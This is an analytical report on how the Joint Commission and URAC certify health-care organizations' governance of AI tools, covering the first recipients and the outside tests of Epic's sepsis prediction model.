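The next item was the data the network had used to evaluate the tool. Klein did not say whether these were results from the network's own patients or figures from the vendor. If the network had tested the tool locally, the reviewer could have asked how many patients the test included, which hospitals they came from, and what error rate the network had decided to accept. With only vendor figures, the reviewer would have confirmed just that someone had read the vendor's material carefully.

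The reviewer also examined how the network had introduced the tool and rated its risk. A high-risk rating should lead to closer monitoring and more training, so a reviewer can check for both to see whether the network acted on the rating.

Finally, the reviewer asked several people connected with the tool, including its users, in detail how they were using it or why they weren't. Klein said the purpose was to learn whether people followed the tool "slavishly" or didn't "even know it exists." He distinguished responsible use from "just responsible implementation."

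One emergency nurse said that staff treat the tool's output as another data point, like a patient's white blood cell count or blood glucose, and consider it alongside everything else they know about the patient. Klein called this "a great way to view AI output," and it is a sensible defense against following software blindly.

The comparison with a blood test has a weakness, though. A white cell count is a separate measurement with a known normal range, while an AI risk score may be calculated partly from that count. If a high count is the main reason the software rates a patient as high risk, a nurse who treats the count and the score as independent warnings counts the same fact twice. Nurses can avoid this only if their training covered what goes into the score. Klein did not say what the emergency department's tool does, so this may not apply to it, but "What is this number based on?"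 would have been a good question to ask the nurse.

Her answer also reached the public through Klein, who had an incentive to pick a good one. It shows that the reviewer talked to front-line staff and that at least one of them had thought about how to use the tool, but it doesn't show how the other nurses use it, particularly on a busy night, when it is hardest to step back and look at the whole.

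### What neither side has published

Neither the network nor the Joint Commission has named the tool in Klein's account or its vendor. They also have not disclosed how many tools the reviewer traced, how many of the 18 hospitals the review covered, or how many people the reviewer interviewed. Three tools out of 30 would be a respectable sample, but with three out of 300, the reviewer would have had to infer almost everything about the network's tools.

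The findings are also private. In its July announcement, Hackensack Meridian Health listed the areas the Joint Commission had evaluated, and Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission commended the network for "a responsible approach to AI adoption." The announcement does not include any weakness the reviewer found or any change the network made as a result. It also has no performance figures, such as how often the heart disease models miss a case or how many patients the hospice pilot flags wrongly.

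Publishing the number of tools traced would help other hospitals and the public judge how far to trust the result, and it wouldn't reveal staff remarks or contract terms. There is a case for keeping those private, because staff may speak more freely to a reviewer if their remarks won't be published, and a vendor may object to the release of its terms.

The Joint Commission does examine results in other programs. In March 2026 it launched its first "outcomes-driven" certifications, one for perinatal care and one for cardiac procedures. For the cardiac program it assesses readmissions, patients' experience and measures specific to each operation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026). Error rates for AI tools would be harder to standardize, because a chatbot and a tumor detector have no common measure. The Joint Commission could still publish whether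 each traced tool had met the measure its hospital chose.

Patients learn little about their own care from the announcement. It opens with a short list of takeaways, which the network labeled "AI generated." One is that patients can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care, and staff receive training to answer. But a patient who doesn't know that software read her scan has no reason to ask. The network may tell patients in other ways, at the bedside or on a form.

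### Three weeks of review and four years of preparation

Healthcare Dive reported that the certification process took three weeks. Neither side has said when the three weeks started and ended, or how much of that time the reviewer spent with the network. The network made its announcement about eight weeks after the program launched, so even a broadly defined process would have taken no longer than that.

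The four years make that speed believable. A network that already has an inventory, risk ratings and training records only has to present them, while a hospital starting from nothing must write policies and then follow them long enough to have evidence of it. Other Joint Commission certifications have also involved long preparation and a brief review. Rutland Regional Medical Center (2026), a 145-bed hospital in Vermont, began working toward a certification in environmental sustainability in early 2025. The Joint Commission reviewed it remotely on April 20, 2026, and the hospital announced its certification ten days later.

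Three weeks is too short for a reviewer to see whether a tool keeps working. Suppose the share of heart disease cases that a model misses rises by one percentage point every six months. Over three weeks it would rise by about a tenth of a point, too little to notice. Over four years it would rise by eight points, which would be obvious in the network's monitoring records if it had kept them. But the reviewer would find that increase only if she read the past results, not if she only confirmed that a monitoring process exists. It is unclear from Klein's account which she did.

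A less flattering explanation for the short review is that the standards may require little beyond what a large, well-organized network already has. Both explanations could be partly true. The Joint Commission has not disclosed whether the reviewer required any corrections or how many applicants have failed or withdrawn. Without that information, the three-week duration is better evidence of how prepared the network was than of how demanding the review is.

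### The network's earlier first certifications

This was the third time in three years that the network, or one of its hospitals, had been first to earn a new Joint Commission certification. The Joint Commission (2023) began offering a voluntary certification in health care equity on July 1, 2023. In August the network's flagship, Hackensack University Medical Center, became the first hospital to earn it.

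That review took place on site and covered more than 40 standards, according to Hackensack Meridian Health's *Hackensack Meridian's Flagship Hackensack University Medical Center Becomes First in the Nation*. The hospital also had to supply three measures of quality or safety, such as rates of cesarean birth or hospital-acquired conditions, broken down by patients' social and demographic characteristics. A reviewer of AI tools could similarly ask for a tool's error rate for each group of patients, and a hospital that had been through the equity review would already know how to divide its data that way.

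Four of the network's hospitals became the first to earn the sustainability certification on March 6, 2024, two months after the program's launch, according to *Hackensack hospitals set bar as 1st in US* in Becker's Hospital Review. They had to measure three sources of greenhouse gas emissions and develop a plan to reduce them. The Joint Commission had originally proposed making sustainability a requirement but made it voluntary after a widespread backlash, chiefly from senior hospital administrators, according to Fierce Healthcare.

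Both programs still seem to be running, though few hospitals have joined. Four of the first eight hospitals to receive the equity certification belonged to Hackensack Meridian, according to Healthcare Innovation's *8 Hospitals Receive Health Care Equity Certification From the Joint Commission*. The Joint Commission appears to have since renamed that program. Its former health equity page is now titled *Excellent Health Outcomes for All*. Texas Health Huguley, a hospital that has earned a certification of that name, reports that 77 American hospitals hold it, which would be the total after roughly three years if the two programs are the same.

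The sustainability program is smaller. In late September 2025, the Indiana health system IU Health became the 25th organization to earn that certification (IU Health, 2025). Rutland was one of five holders in New England the following spring. The *2026 Sustainable Healthcare Certification Manual* (2025), from the Joint Commission's publishing arm, Joint Commission Resources, contains requirements that took effect on January 1, 2026, so the program continued at least into that year.

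The network's experience with certification makes it an unusual test of the AI program. In 2023 its flagship already held 30 other Joint Commission certifications, which the network said was the most of any hospital in the country. Its staff know how to assemble documents for a reviewer and prepare colleagues for an interview. A hospital with equally careful AI governance but less practice might need much longer than three weeks. Being first also doesn't show that the network governs AI better than others do. "It just so happens that we completed the assessment first," Klein said.

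### Later recipients

No other organization appears to have announced the AI certification by early December 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's list of Joint Commission activities, updated on November 4, names only Hackensack Meridian. The list is weak evidence on its own, because it is a news digest and hospitals sometimes wait to publicize an award. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, told Healthcare Dive in August that many of the coalition's health system members were preparing to follow.

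The AI program certified one recipient in six months, a slower pace than the earlier programs, but the counts are not quite comparable. The Joint Commission certified individual hospitals for equity and sustainability, while its AI certification went to a network with 18 hospitals. Preparing for the AI certification may also take longer. A hospital that began when CHAI released its playbooks in late May would have had about six months to build an inventory, rate its tools and collect monitoring results, whereas Hackensack Meridian had four years.

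If the AI program grows like the other two, it will reach dozens of organizations in its first few years, a tiny fraction of the 80% of American health care organizations that the Joint Commission hoped to reach with its AI work. Growth could well be faster, since nearly all hospitals are buying AI and so have more reason to seek approval for it than for their carbon emissions. Jonathan Perlin, who led the Joint Commission when it launched all three programs, retires at the end of 2026. James Merlino, its chief operating officer, will succeed him as chief executive on January 1, 2027, and take over the effort to recruit hospitals.

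## What URAC's AI accreditation requires

URAC launched its AI accreditation on September 15, 2025, two days before the Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance and more than eight months before the Joint Commission launched its certification. URAC's program also covers organizations that the Joint Commission's does not. A hospital, insurer or pharmacy can apply as a user of AI, and a software company as a developer. An organization that both uses and develops AI can seek one or both approvals, so a customer needs to check which it holds.

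### How URAC built the program

URAC had already added AI standards to its telehealth accreditation, including a requirement that organizations tell consumers, providers and regulators how they use and store data (URAC, 2024). For the separate AI program, it convened an advisory committee of insurance plans, providers, pharmacies, technology companies and legal teams, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*.

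In April 2025, URAC named six of the organizations represented on the committee: the health technology company Verily, the insurers' trade association AHIP, Northwell Health, Aidoc (which sells AI for reading medical scans), Pfizer and MD Anderson Cancer Center. None of the six is a patient group. By the launch, the committee had 29 members (URAC, 2025). Some worked for companies that could one day apply under the developer standards. These members know where software tends to fail, but they also have a reason to prefer rules their employers already meet.

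Shawn Griffin, the physician who runs URAC, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC had developed this program faster than its others, partly because of the lack of federal regulation. He expected to update the program within the first few months of accrediting organizations. URAC can change the standards immediately if a safety problem arises and notify every organization it has accredited, which a federal agency would struggle to do.

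### What every applicant must document

URAC sells the full standards as a PDF, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), for $295. The best free guide is a set of slides, *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (2026), which Griffin presented to a group of state insurance legislators. The slides give the heading of every requirement but not the wording. By a count of those headings, 24 requirements apply to everyone, 10 more to users and 14 more to developers.

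Under the shared requirements, an applicant needs a way to track and comply with the laws that apply to it. It also needs written contracts and a process for managing them. To protect consumer information, it must have privacy and security measures, internal safeguards and a risk assessment.

Other requirements cover an impact analysis, a scalability analysis, a technical analysis and a business continuity plan. URAC's headings don't define these terms, but a continuity plan might, for example, explain how a pharmacy that uses AI to sort refill requests would get urgent drugs to patients when the software is down.

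Staff management covers clinical credentials, employment screening, training, a code of ethical conduct and employee engagement. Applicants must also show clinical, technical and ethical leadership. In practice, this may differ little from the Joint Commission's approach to AI committees, though it looks stricter. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that URAC would ask a community health center and a large academic hospital the same governance questions but wouldn't expect identical answers, and that approval would not require 27 full-time people. One person could perhaps fill two of the three leadership roles, but that isn't clear from the headings.

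Many of URAC's requirements are ordinary good management. Of the 34 that apply to a user of AI, 11 belong to standards without "AI" in their label, such as those on employment screening and the upkeep of policies. URAC probably carried these over from its other programs. They are useful, because a company that can't keep its policies up to date is unlikely to keep an AI inventory up to date either. But a company that already holds another URAC accreditation may have done a good part of the work before it starts reviewing its AI.

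### The developer pathway

Developers must document how they built and trained a system and how they govern the data. They must also cover testing before release, validation and evaluation, and how they handle drift and "false findings," which presumably means incorrect outputs. They also need a management plan for their AI systems and must evaluate it every year.

Six of the 14 developer requirements concern disclosure. The developer must have a disclosure procedure and must disclose the intended use, ethical development, data features, testing, and performance limits. Fierce Healthcare describes these as disclosures to customers. A hospital following the 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI would ask a vendor about much the same things, and an accredited developer should have the answers ready. That could save a small clinic a good deal of effort.

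Drift is harder for a developer to handle. A developer can test a new version of its software before releasing it, but it can't tell that a customer's patients have changed unless the customer sends back results. How well the developer's procedure for drift works therefore depends on its contracts and its customers' monitoring.

### The user pathway

Users also need a management plan and an annual evaluation of it. The yearly interval is more specific than the 2025 guidance, which left the timing of checks to each hospital. However, the annual evaluation of the plan doesn't necessarily include a test of each tool.

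The user must test and monitor the AI in its own setting and verify that the tool suits its own population. Staff training must cover what the tool is for, which patients it applies to, and its results. URAC also requires an assessment of responsible use. The user must have procedures for disclosing its use of AI and the impact of that use. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that reviewers would ask whether an organization informs both patients and providers, and whether it has a plan for when something goes wrong. The headings don't show whether a user must tell patients every time or only in some circumstances, which is where the 2025 guidance was weakest.

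The two pathways complement each other best when a tool is used on patients unlike those it was built on. Suppose a company sells software that predicts which patients will stop taking their medicine. In the company's tests, mostly on people in their fifties, the software identifies 80 of every 100 who stop. A pharmacy whose customers are mostly in their seventies buys it. The developer should have disclosed the ages in its data, and the pharmacy should have checked the software on its own records. If the pharmacy finds that the software identifies only 50 of every 100, the process has worked up to that point.

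What has to happen next is less clear. None of the headings mentions a minimum level of accuracy. The full text might contain one, but that seems unlikely, because URAC says on the program's web page that the accreditation "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness." As with the Joint Commission's certification, the pharmacy could probably keep the software or drop it and still be approved, as long as it documented its reasons.

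URAC's marketing is harder to reconcile with that disclaimer. Its page for developers, *Health Care AI*, invites them to "Position your AI product as the gold standard for safety," with the disclaimer lower on the page. HIT Consultant's *Hospital AI Implementation* (2025) makes a stronger claim, telling clinicians that an accredited tool "meets defined safety and performance standards," which URAC's disclaimer contradicts. Accreditation is evidence that a developer tests its products and discloses their limits, but a buyer still has to read the test results.

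### The review and the anonymized decision

Applicants begin by submitting documents. In general instructions that are not specific to AI, URAC advises them to upload one document for each requirement and mark the exact passage that meets it. A reviewer scores any document without a marked passage as "Not Met," according to URAC's *We are here to guide you every step of the way*. A user of AI might therefore submit a few dozen documents.

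If something is missing, the reviewer explains what would satisfy the standard and asks the applicant to try again. URAC allows up to two rounds of these requests, according to its *Everything you need to know to help with your accreditation process*. The reviewer then meets staff and leaders, in person or by video, and looks at files to see whether daily practice matches the policies.

The same reviewer scores the documents, coaches the applicant through the corrections and conducts the interviews. URAC presents this as an educational approach, and it probably does leave applicants with better policies, but the reviewer ends up judging documents they helped to improve. Applicants can also prepare for the interviews, because they receive an agenda with the topics about a month ahead, and URAC's reviewers recommend practice interviews and mock audits. Rehearsed answers are weaker evidence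 of what staff do on an ordinary day than answers to unexpected questions.

URAC's reviewers are nurses and pharmacists. They are well placed to judge whether a pharmacist would notice a wrong output, but many clinicians lack the statistical training needed to judge how a developer validated a model. URAC may bring in technical help for AI reviews, though its general guidance doesn't mention any. URAC also refuses documents that contain protected health information. Reviewers may see patient records while watching staff at work but may not copy them, so they are unlikely to rerun a test and would have to rely on the applicant's summary of the results.

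After the interviews, the reviewer writes a summary report with the applicant's identity removed and sends it to URAC's Accreditation Committee, which makes the decision. "Nobody can buy our accreditation," Griffin told Fierce Healthcare. The committee is independent of the reviewer but is part of URAC, though Fierce Healthcare called it an independent review board. URAC says committee members may come from organizations it has already accredited. Anonymity is valuable because a member might otherwise knowingly vote on a competitor or a customer.

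Removing the applicant's name works better in programs with many applicants. One pharmacy would be hard to recognize among hundreds of similar ones, but in a new program with a handful of applicants, a committee member who knows the industry might identify a company from a description of its product. Anonymity also doesn't correct a weak review. The committee sees only what the reviewer chose to report, so if she missed an untested tool, the committee will probably miss it too.

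URAC says its review usually takes four to five months from application to decision, compared with the three weeks reported for Hackensack Meridian. URAC's total includes time for applicants to correct their documents and a committee stage that may take up to 90 days, so the longer duration isn't evidence that its review is more thorough.

### Fee, term and withdrawal

URAC does not publish a price for the AI accreditation. Its fees depend on factors such as the size of the business and the number of sites, and an applicant that fails gets no refund. URAC also does not say in its announcements how many applicants have failed or what reviewers found wrong at the ones that passed.

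Accreditation lasts three years. During that time, URAC selects some organizations at random for a monitoring review, usually by video and with advance notice. An organization that isn't selected may go the full three years without another review. Some URAC programs also require organizations to report performance measures every year, but it is unclear whether the AI program does.

Accredited organizations must tell URAC about any "material changes" within 30 days. Its examples are corporate, such as a new owner, a new site or a government investigation. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include replacing the model inside an AI product, which could affect patients more than a new site would. An AI developer might replace its model several times in three years. If URAC doesn't count that as a material change, it could be vouching for how a company handles software that no reviewer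 asked about.

URAC's public guidance also doesn't explain when it would withdraw an accreditation. The terms may be in the agreement that each applicant signs. In another program, URAC withdrew accreditation from BHM Healthcare Solutions, a company that reviews medical decisions for insurers. It did so after finding, among other problems, that someone could change a medical reviewer's decision without the reviewer knowing, contrary to BHM's own policy. BHM sued, and a federal court dismissed its claims and found that URAC had followed a fair process, according to JD Supra. URAC can therefore act when an organization doesn't follow its own policy, and an AI tool that altered a reviewer's decision would raise the same concern.

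URAC also accepts written complaints about the organizations it accredits and will withhold the sender's name from the organization on request. Employees and business customers are more likely than patients to file them.

### How the two programs differ

| | Joint Commission certification | URAC accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Any health care organization, by most accounts; aimed at hospitals and health systems | Hospitals, health systems, insurers, other providers and AI companies |
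| Are developers covered? | No | Yes, through a separate pathway |
| How reviewers gather evidence | In the one review described publicly, by picking a tool from the inventory, examining its documents and interviewing its users | By scoring documents against each requirement, requesting corrections, then interviewing staff and checking files |
| Who decides | The Joint Commission, which has not announced an anonymized stage | A URAC committee that sees an anonymized report |

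A Joint Commission reviewer who follows one tool from purchase to patient care may find that nurses ignore it, but learns little about the tools she didn't pick. URAC's reviewer checks every requirement, but could still approve an organization whose practice falls short of its policies if the interviews are short or well rehearsed. A hospital looking for its own problems might do well to combine the two methods, checking its policies against a full list of requirements and then tracing a few tools without warning.

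Katten notes that the Joint Commission and CHAI did not intend their guidance to direct the development of AI tools. A hospital that builds its own AI could therefore earn the certification without anyone asking in detail how it trained a model. URAC's developer pathway covers that work, but none of the eight organizations URAC had accredited by September 4, 2026, appears to be a hospital. They work in areas such as pharmacy, online mental health care and medical review.

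### Two programs that are both "first of their kind"

URAC called its program "first-of-its-kind" when it launched in September 2025. The following June, Joint Commission (2026) announced a certification that was "First of Its Kind Exclusively Designed for Healthcare Organizations." URAC's program is also open to software companies, so the Joint Commission's could still be the first for health care organizations alone. Trade coverage tended to omit "exclusively," which made the two claims look contradictory.

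Both claims should be read narrowly, even with their qualifiers. The American College of Radiology had been recognizing imaging facilities for their AI governance since 2024, though only in one specialty. DirectTrust (2026), a nonprofit alliance that accredits organizations for the secure exchange of health data, announced a trial version of its own AI accreditation in September 2025, the same month as URAC's launch. It accredited two companies, D.A.W. Systems and ZeOmega, on June 9, 2026, seven weeks before Hackensack Meridian announced its certification and eight weeks before URAC announced its first accreditations.

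Those two companies earned DirectTrust's lower level, which is for organizations that have AI policies but have not yet fully deployed AI systems. The higher level adds measuring and managing systems in operation, and only one company, Inpriva, was a candidate for it in June. Hackensack Meridian's reviewer, by contrast, questioned nurses about a tool they were already using. DirectTrust has published its final criteria, which gives it one clear advantage over URAC for anyone judging what an approval is worth.

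## Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, the first companies URAC accredited

The three companies URAC named on August 3, 2026 use AI for different kinds of work. Guidehealth uses it to help decide which patients get a nurse's attention, RediMinds to manage payment disputes, and SandsRx to run a pharmacy. URAC accredited Guidehealth and RediMinds as both developers and users of AI, and SandsRx only as a user.

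### Guidehealth and the choice of patients

Guidehealth works with health systems, insurers and employers on value-based care, an arrangement that pays providers partly for keeping patients healthy and costs down. Its software predicts which patients most need help, and its staff, called Healthguides, support doctors' practices remotely. According to URAC (2026), Guidehealth also uses AI to connect patients with care programs and to support the nurses who manage their care.

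The most important decision here is who gets a call. Suppose a health plan has 10,000 members with chronic illnesses and enough nurses to follow 200 of them. The software ranks the members, and the nurses start at the top. If it ranks people by their past medical spending, a man who skipped appointments because he had no car will look healthier than he is and may rank 900th. Nobody refuses him anything, but he never hears from a nurse and has no way of knowing that he might have.

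Mistakes like this are hard to find because the program affects which patients later go to the hospital. If the software flags a woman with heart failure and a nurse's calls keep her out of the hospital, a check of later hospital stays will make her look like a false alarm. Guidehealth would do better to study patients whom nobody called, or to compare the software's ranking with the nurses' judgment of who needed help. URAC requires testing and monitoring but has not said which method Guidehealth uses.

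The health plan could also pay for a benefit it didn't get. Patients who cost $60,000 in one year often cost much less the next, because many of them had an operation or an accident that won't happen again. If the software picks patients after an expensive year and their average cost falls to $40,000, some of that $20,000 drop would have happened without a nurse's help. To know how much, the plan would need to compare them with similar patients outside the program.

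Guidehealth both develops and uses its software, and its own staff deal with patients, so it can see some of the results itself instead of waiting for customers to report drift. The drawback is that the people checking the software work for the company that sells it.

Guidehealth also has a conversational AI platform, RoseConnect, which holds a seal from the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that evaluates digital health software. URAC accredited the company rather than the product, and its announcement does not name RoseConnect, so a customer would have to ask whether the reviewers looked at it. This matters if the platform talks directly with patients, because it might treat a report of chest tightness as a request for a routine appointment.

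In September 2025, Guidehealth announced that URAC had also accredited it for utilization management, which means reviewing whether a treatment is necessary before a plan pays for it. Nothing in URAC's description of the AI accreditation suggests that Guidehealth uses AI for this. If it did, a mistake could lead to a refusal of treatment, which is much more serious than a missed phone call. A customer shouldn't read the two accreditations together as approval of AI for coverage decisions.

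### RediMinds and payment disputes

RediMinds is a technology and AI consulting firm that specializes in health care. URAC accredited it for the technology behind its Center for Independent Dispute Resolution. URAC says AI powers "data workflows" and improves case management there.

The No Surprises Act, a federal law in force since 2022, created a process called independent dispute resolution for certain bills from outside an insurer's network. Suppose a woman has emergency surgery at a hospital in her plan's network, but the anesthesiologist isn't in the network. Before the law, he could often bill her for whatever her insurer didn't pay. Now she owes roughly what she would have owed an in-network doctor, and the anesthesiologist and the insurer have to settle the rest between themselves.

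The insurer first pays what it considers right, or refuses to pay. If the doctor disagrees, the two sides have 30 business days to negotiate. After that, either can take the dispute to an outside organization that the federal government has certified to decide such cases. This organization checks that the dispute qualifies, and each side proposes one payment amount and submits its evidence.

The arbiter must choose one of the two figures. She considers the insurer's median in-network rate for the service in that area, along with evidence such as how sick the patient was and how experienced the doctor was. She may not consider the doctor's usual charge or what Medicare pays. The loser pays the arbiter's fee, and courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds.

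Because the arbiter has to pick one side's figure, a small error in preparing the case can have a large effect. Say the insurer offers $400, the anesthesiologist asks for $900, and the arbiter picks whichever is closer to the value she thinks the evidence supports. If she puts that value at $660, the anesthesiologist wins, because that is just above the $650 midpoint. But suppose an AI summary of the file leaves out a page on how sick the patient was, so she arrives at $640. The insurer then wins, and the $20 error lowers the payment by $500.

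If software prepared thousands of files and tended to omit the same type of document, it would repeatedly favor the same side. A large insurer might notice the pattern in its results, but a small medical practice with three disputes a year never would. Software could also cause harm earlier, for example by marking a valid dispute as ineligible or losing track of a deadline.

The patient has less at stake, because her share of the bill doesn't depend on who wins. Her main risk is to her privacy, since the file may describe her diagnosis and treatment. If arbiters regularly chose figures that were too high, insurers might eventually raise premiums for her and everyone else to cover the cost.

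The severity of these risks depends on how much RediMinds lets the AI do. Sorting documents is a modest task, but suggesting which offer should win would come close to deciding the case. URAC's wording sounds more like sorting documents, but it is too general to rule out suggesting a winner. URAC also does not say in its announcements whether the center is one of the federally certified organizations.

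URAC has a separate designation for organizations that handle disputes under the No Surprises Act, with standards for fairness, transparency and quality. According to URAC, FHAS was the first organization to earn it. An insurer or doctor who wants to know whether a center manages disputes fairly would learn more from that designation than from the AI accreditation, which covers how RediMinds governs its software.

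### SandsRx and pharmacy work

SandsRx is a specialty pharmacy, which dispenses expensive drugs for conditions like cancer and multiple sclerosis. These drugs often need refrigeration, an insurer's approval and follow-up with the patient. URAC accredited SandsRx for using AI to make its operations more efficient and to "scale patient services," which presumably means serving more patients without hiring staff at the same rate. The announcements don't name the tools or the companies that made them.

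Tools for routine operations can still harm patients. Suppose a specialty pharmacy uses software to handle 1,000 refill requests a week, and the software passes 50 unusual ones to a pharmacist. If ten of the other 950 come from patients who have just started a second drug that interacts with the first, nobody looks at those ten. A pharmacist could check 100 of the 950 at random each week and would find about one such case on average. Without these checks, the pharmacy could believe for months that the software was catching every request that needed review.

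The same sort of error can also cost insurers money. A month's supply of a specialty drug can cost several thousand dollars, and a pharmacy generally can't resell a drug once a patient has received it. If software sends a refill after the doctor has stopped the treatment, the insurer may pay for drugs that the patient throws away.

URAC accredited SandsRx only as a user of AI, so the pharmacy would have to ask a vendor how the vendor's software was built, and that vendor might not hold URAC's developer accreditation.

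### What the companies say they changed

*Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), which Becker's Hospital Review published on August 28, gives an applicant's account of URAC's review and presents the program as a way to ensure trustworthy AI governance. Companies that pass have an incentive to praise the review, so the most useful accounts name something a company did differently afterward.

Of the three executives quoted in URAC's announcement, only Madhu Reddiboina, founder and chief executive of RediMinds, gave specifics. Reddiboina said the review had pushed the company to examine how people use AI day to day. RediMinds then strengthened its training on "shadow AI," staff use of AI tools their employer hasn't approved. It also clarified what information employees may enter into public AI tools and expanded its disclosures.

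The founder's account is fairly believable because it is slightly awkward for RediMinds, which advises others on AI, to acknowledge that its own rules on public AI tools needed clarifying. The change also fits the company's work, since an employee with a deadline might paste a long dispute file into a public chatbot to get a summary. That would send a patient's details outside the company with no record in its inventory of approved tools.

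But better training doesn't necessarily change what people do. RediMinds could check whether it did by counting visits to public chatbots from its computers before and after the training, although that would miss employees who use their own phones. URAC later advertised a 30-minute webinar with Reddiboina on preparing staff for AI. Its topics included separate training for clinical and non-clinical employees and ways to evaluate whether training works, but URAC's description includes no results from RediMinds.

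Stephen McGee, the chief compliance officer of SandsRx, said the accreditation had challenged the pharmacy to strengthen how it evaluates, monitors and governs AI. That description is broad enough to cover either a weekly check of refill requests or a longer policy document. McGee also said the pharmacy was now more confident that it was using AI without compromising patient safety. This is the company's own conclusion, because URAC's accreditation does not certify that an AI system is safe. Michael Gleeson, Guidehealth's chief growth and technology officer, praised the accreditation's emphasis on oversight and patient safety but did not mention any change.

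Some of the coverage made these statements sound like findings. Pennic wrote that the process forces organizations to reduce shadow AI and restrict what staff enter into AI tools, which generalizes one company's account of itself to every applicant. Pennic also described Guidehealth's accreditation as "verifying human-in-the-loop oversight" (people supervising the AI's work) in nursing and patient engagement. URAC's announcement says that Guidehealth's AI supports nurses, but not that reviewers verified how closely the nurses supervise it.

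URAC says it reviews organizational accountability, including how a company defines its uses of AI, monitors them and manages their risks. It has not disclosed how many AI uses each of the three companies has or how many its reviewers examined in detail. Raths's *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation* quotes URAC's Shawn Griffin as having "seen organizations say they have thousands of uses for AI." The three companies probably have far fewer.

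### The eight accredited organizations

A fourth company had announced its accreditation before URAC named the "first" three. TimelyCare (2026), which provides online care to students at more than 500 American campuses, announced it on July 29, the same day as Hackensack Meridian Health. Its accreditation, as both developer and user, runs through August 1, 2029. Since URAC's term is three years, the accreditation probably took effect around August 1, 2026, two days before URAC's announcement. URAC may have gone by the order of its committee's decisions, or it may have grouped the companies that were ready for a joint announcement, but in either case being among the first three means little.

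TimelyCare may have the most at stake of the four if its AI makes a mistake. Its services include counseling, psychiatric care and a crisis line, though it did not say which of them use AI. Bob Booth, its chief care officer, said that AI operates within defined workflows that support human oversight and "appropriate escalation," which presumably means handing a case to a person when necessary. If the company used AI to sort students' messages, a failure to escalate could delay help for a suicidal student.

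TimelyCare's chief executive, Luke Hejl, said the accreditation gives campuses independent assurance that the company has the governance and safeguards to use AI safely. The announcement describes a narrower review, which evaluates whether a company's documented policies, practices and oversight reflect its stated AI principles. A college deciding whether to sign a contract should also ask how many at-risk students the AI failed to pass to a counselor in the past year, and how TimelyCare determined that number.

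By September 4, 2026, URAC had accredited eight organizations:

- DrRx
- Guidehealth
- Hive Solutions
- Managed Medical Review Organization
- Pharmesol
- RediMinds
- SandsRx
- TimelyCare

URAC called the program one of the fastest-adopted in its history. URAC does not appear to have announced any more AI accreditations by early December.

None of the eight is a hospital system, although hospitals can apply. Hospitals have less reason to go to URAC, because many already deal with the Joint Commission for their Medicare status and can now seek AI certification from it. Companies that sell to hospitals and insurers have more reason to apply. On its program page, URAC promises AI developers "faster procurement" and less hesitation from buyers. The program's quick growth is therefore better evidence that vendors want a credential than that hospitals are overseeing their AI more closely.

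Some of the eight had also been through a URAC review before. TimelyCare has held URAC's telehealth accreditation since 2022, and Guidehealth had passed the utilization management review less than a year earlier. Both would have known how to prepare documents for URAC's reviewers, much as Hackensack Meridian knew what to expect from the Joint Commission. No hospital has yet publicly shown how well URAC's standards work across dozens of departments.

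## What a governance review would find in a hospital warning system

Software that warns staff when a patient is getting worse is a good test of the two programs. Hundreds of hospitals use the same few products, and outside researchers have measured how well some of them work. Their results can help show whether a reviewer who followed the published requirements would have noticed a product that worked poorly.

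### A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a reaction to severe infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, the electronic records company, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The software gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model. They compared its scores with what happened to patients during 38,455 stays at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic's model got 0.63 on the usual measure, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

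In 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model would flag 181 patients, but only 22 of them would develop sepsis. It would miss the other 44 sepsis cases and raise 159 false alarms. A nurse who answered every alert would find sepsis about one time in eight.

Most of the 22 patients got antibiotics in time anyway, so the model was less useful than that number suggests. It flagged only about five patients per 1,000 stays who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to answer nearly 40 alerts for each of these patients.

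Epic had reported better figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition he considered "imprecise." A hospital that asked Epic for its test results would therefore have received a real analysis, but a less useful one than an analysis based on a more precise definition of sepsis.

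The original model also used antibiotics as one of its predictors. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives this as another possible reason for the model's poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection, so the model could be credited with predicting what the doctor already suspected.

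Other hospitals got very different results from the same software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A hospital could not have learned from Michigan's or any other hospital's results how well the model would work on its own wards.

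### The 2022 version

Epic released a rebuilt model in November 2022. The original was a formula with fixed weights, but the new one combines many small decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own past patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems. All four had used the original for their alerts and kept it running in the background after they switched, so the researchers could compare the two. The new version scored higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

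The researchers then looked at the alert setting that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site. The table converts their results to figures per 1,000 patients.

| Health system | Alert setting (0 to 100) | Patients with sepsis | Caught before onset | False alarms (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 38 | 110 |
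| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | 21 | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 11 | 40 |

Michigan would get about as many false alarms as in the 2021 study but catch 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. This is a real improvement, although the comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

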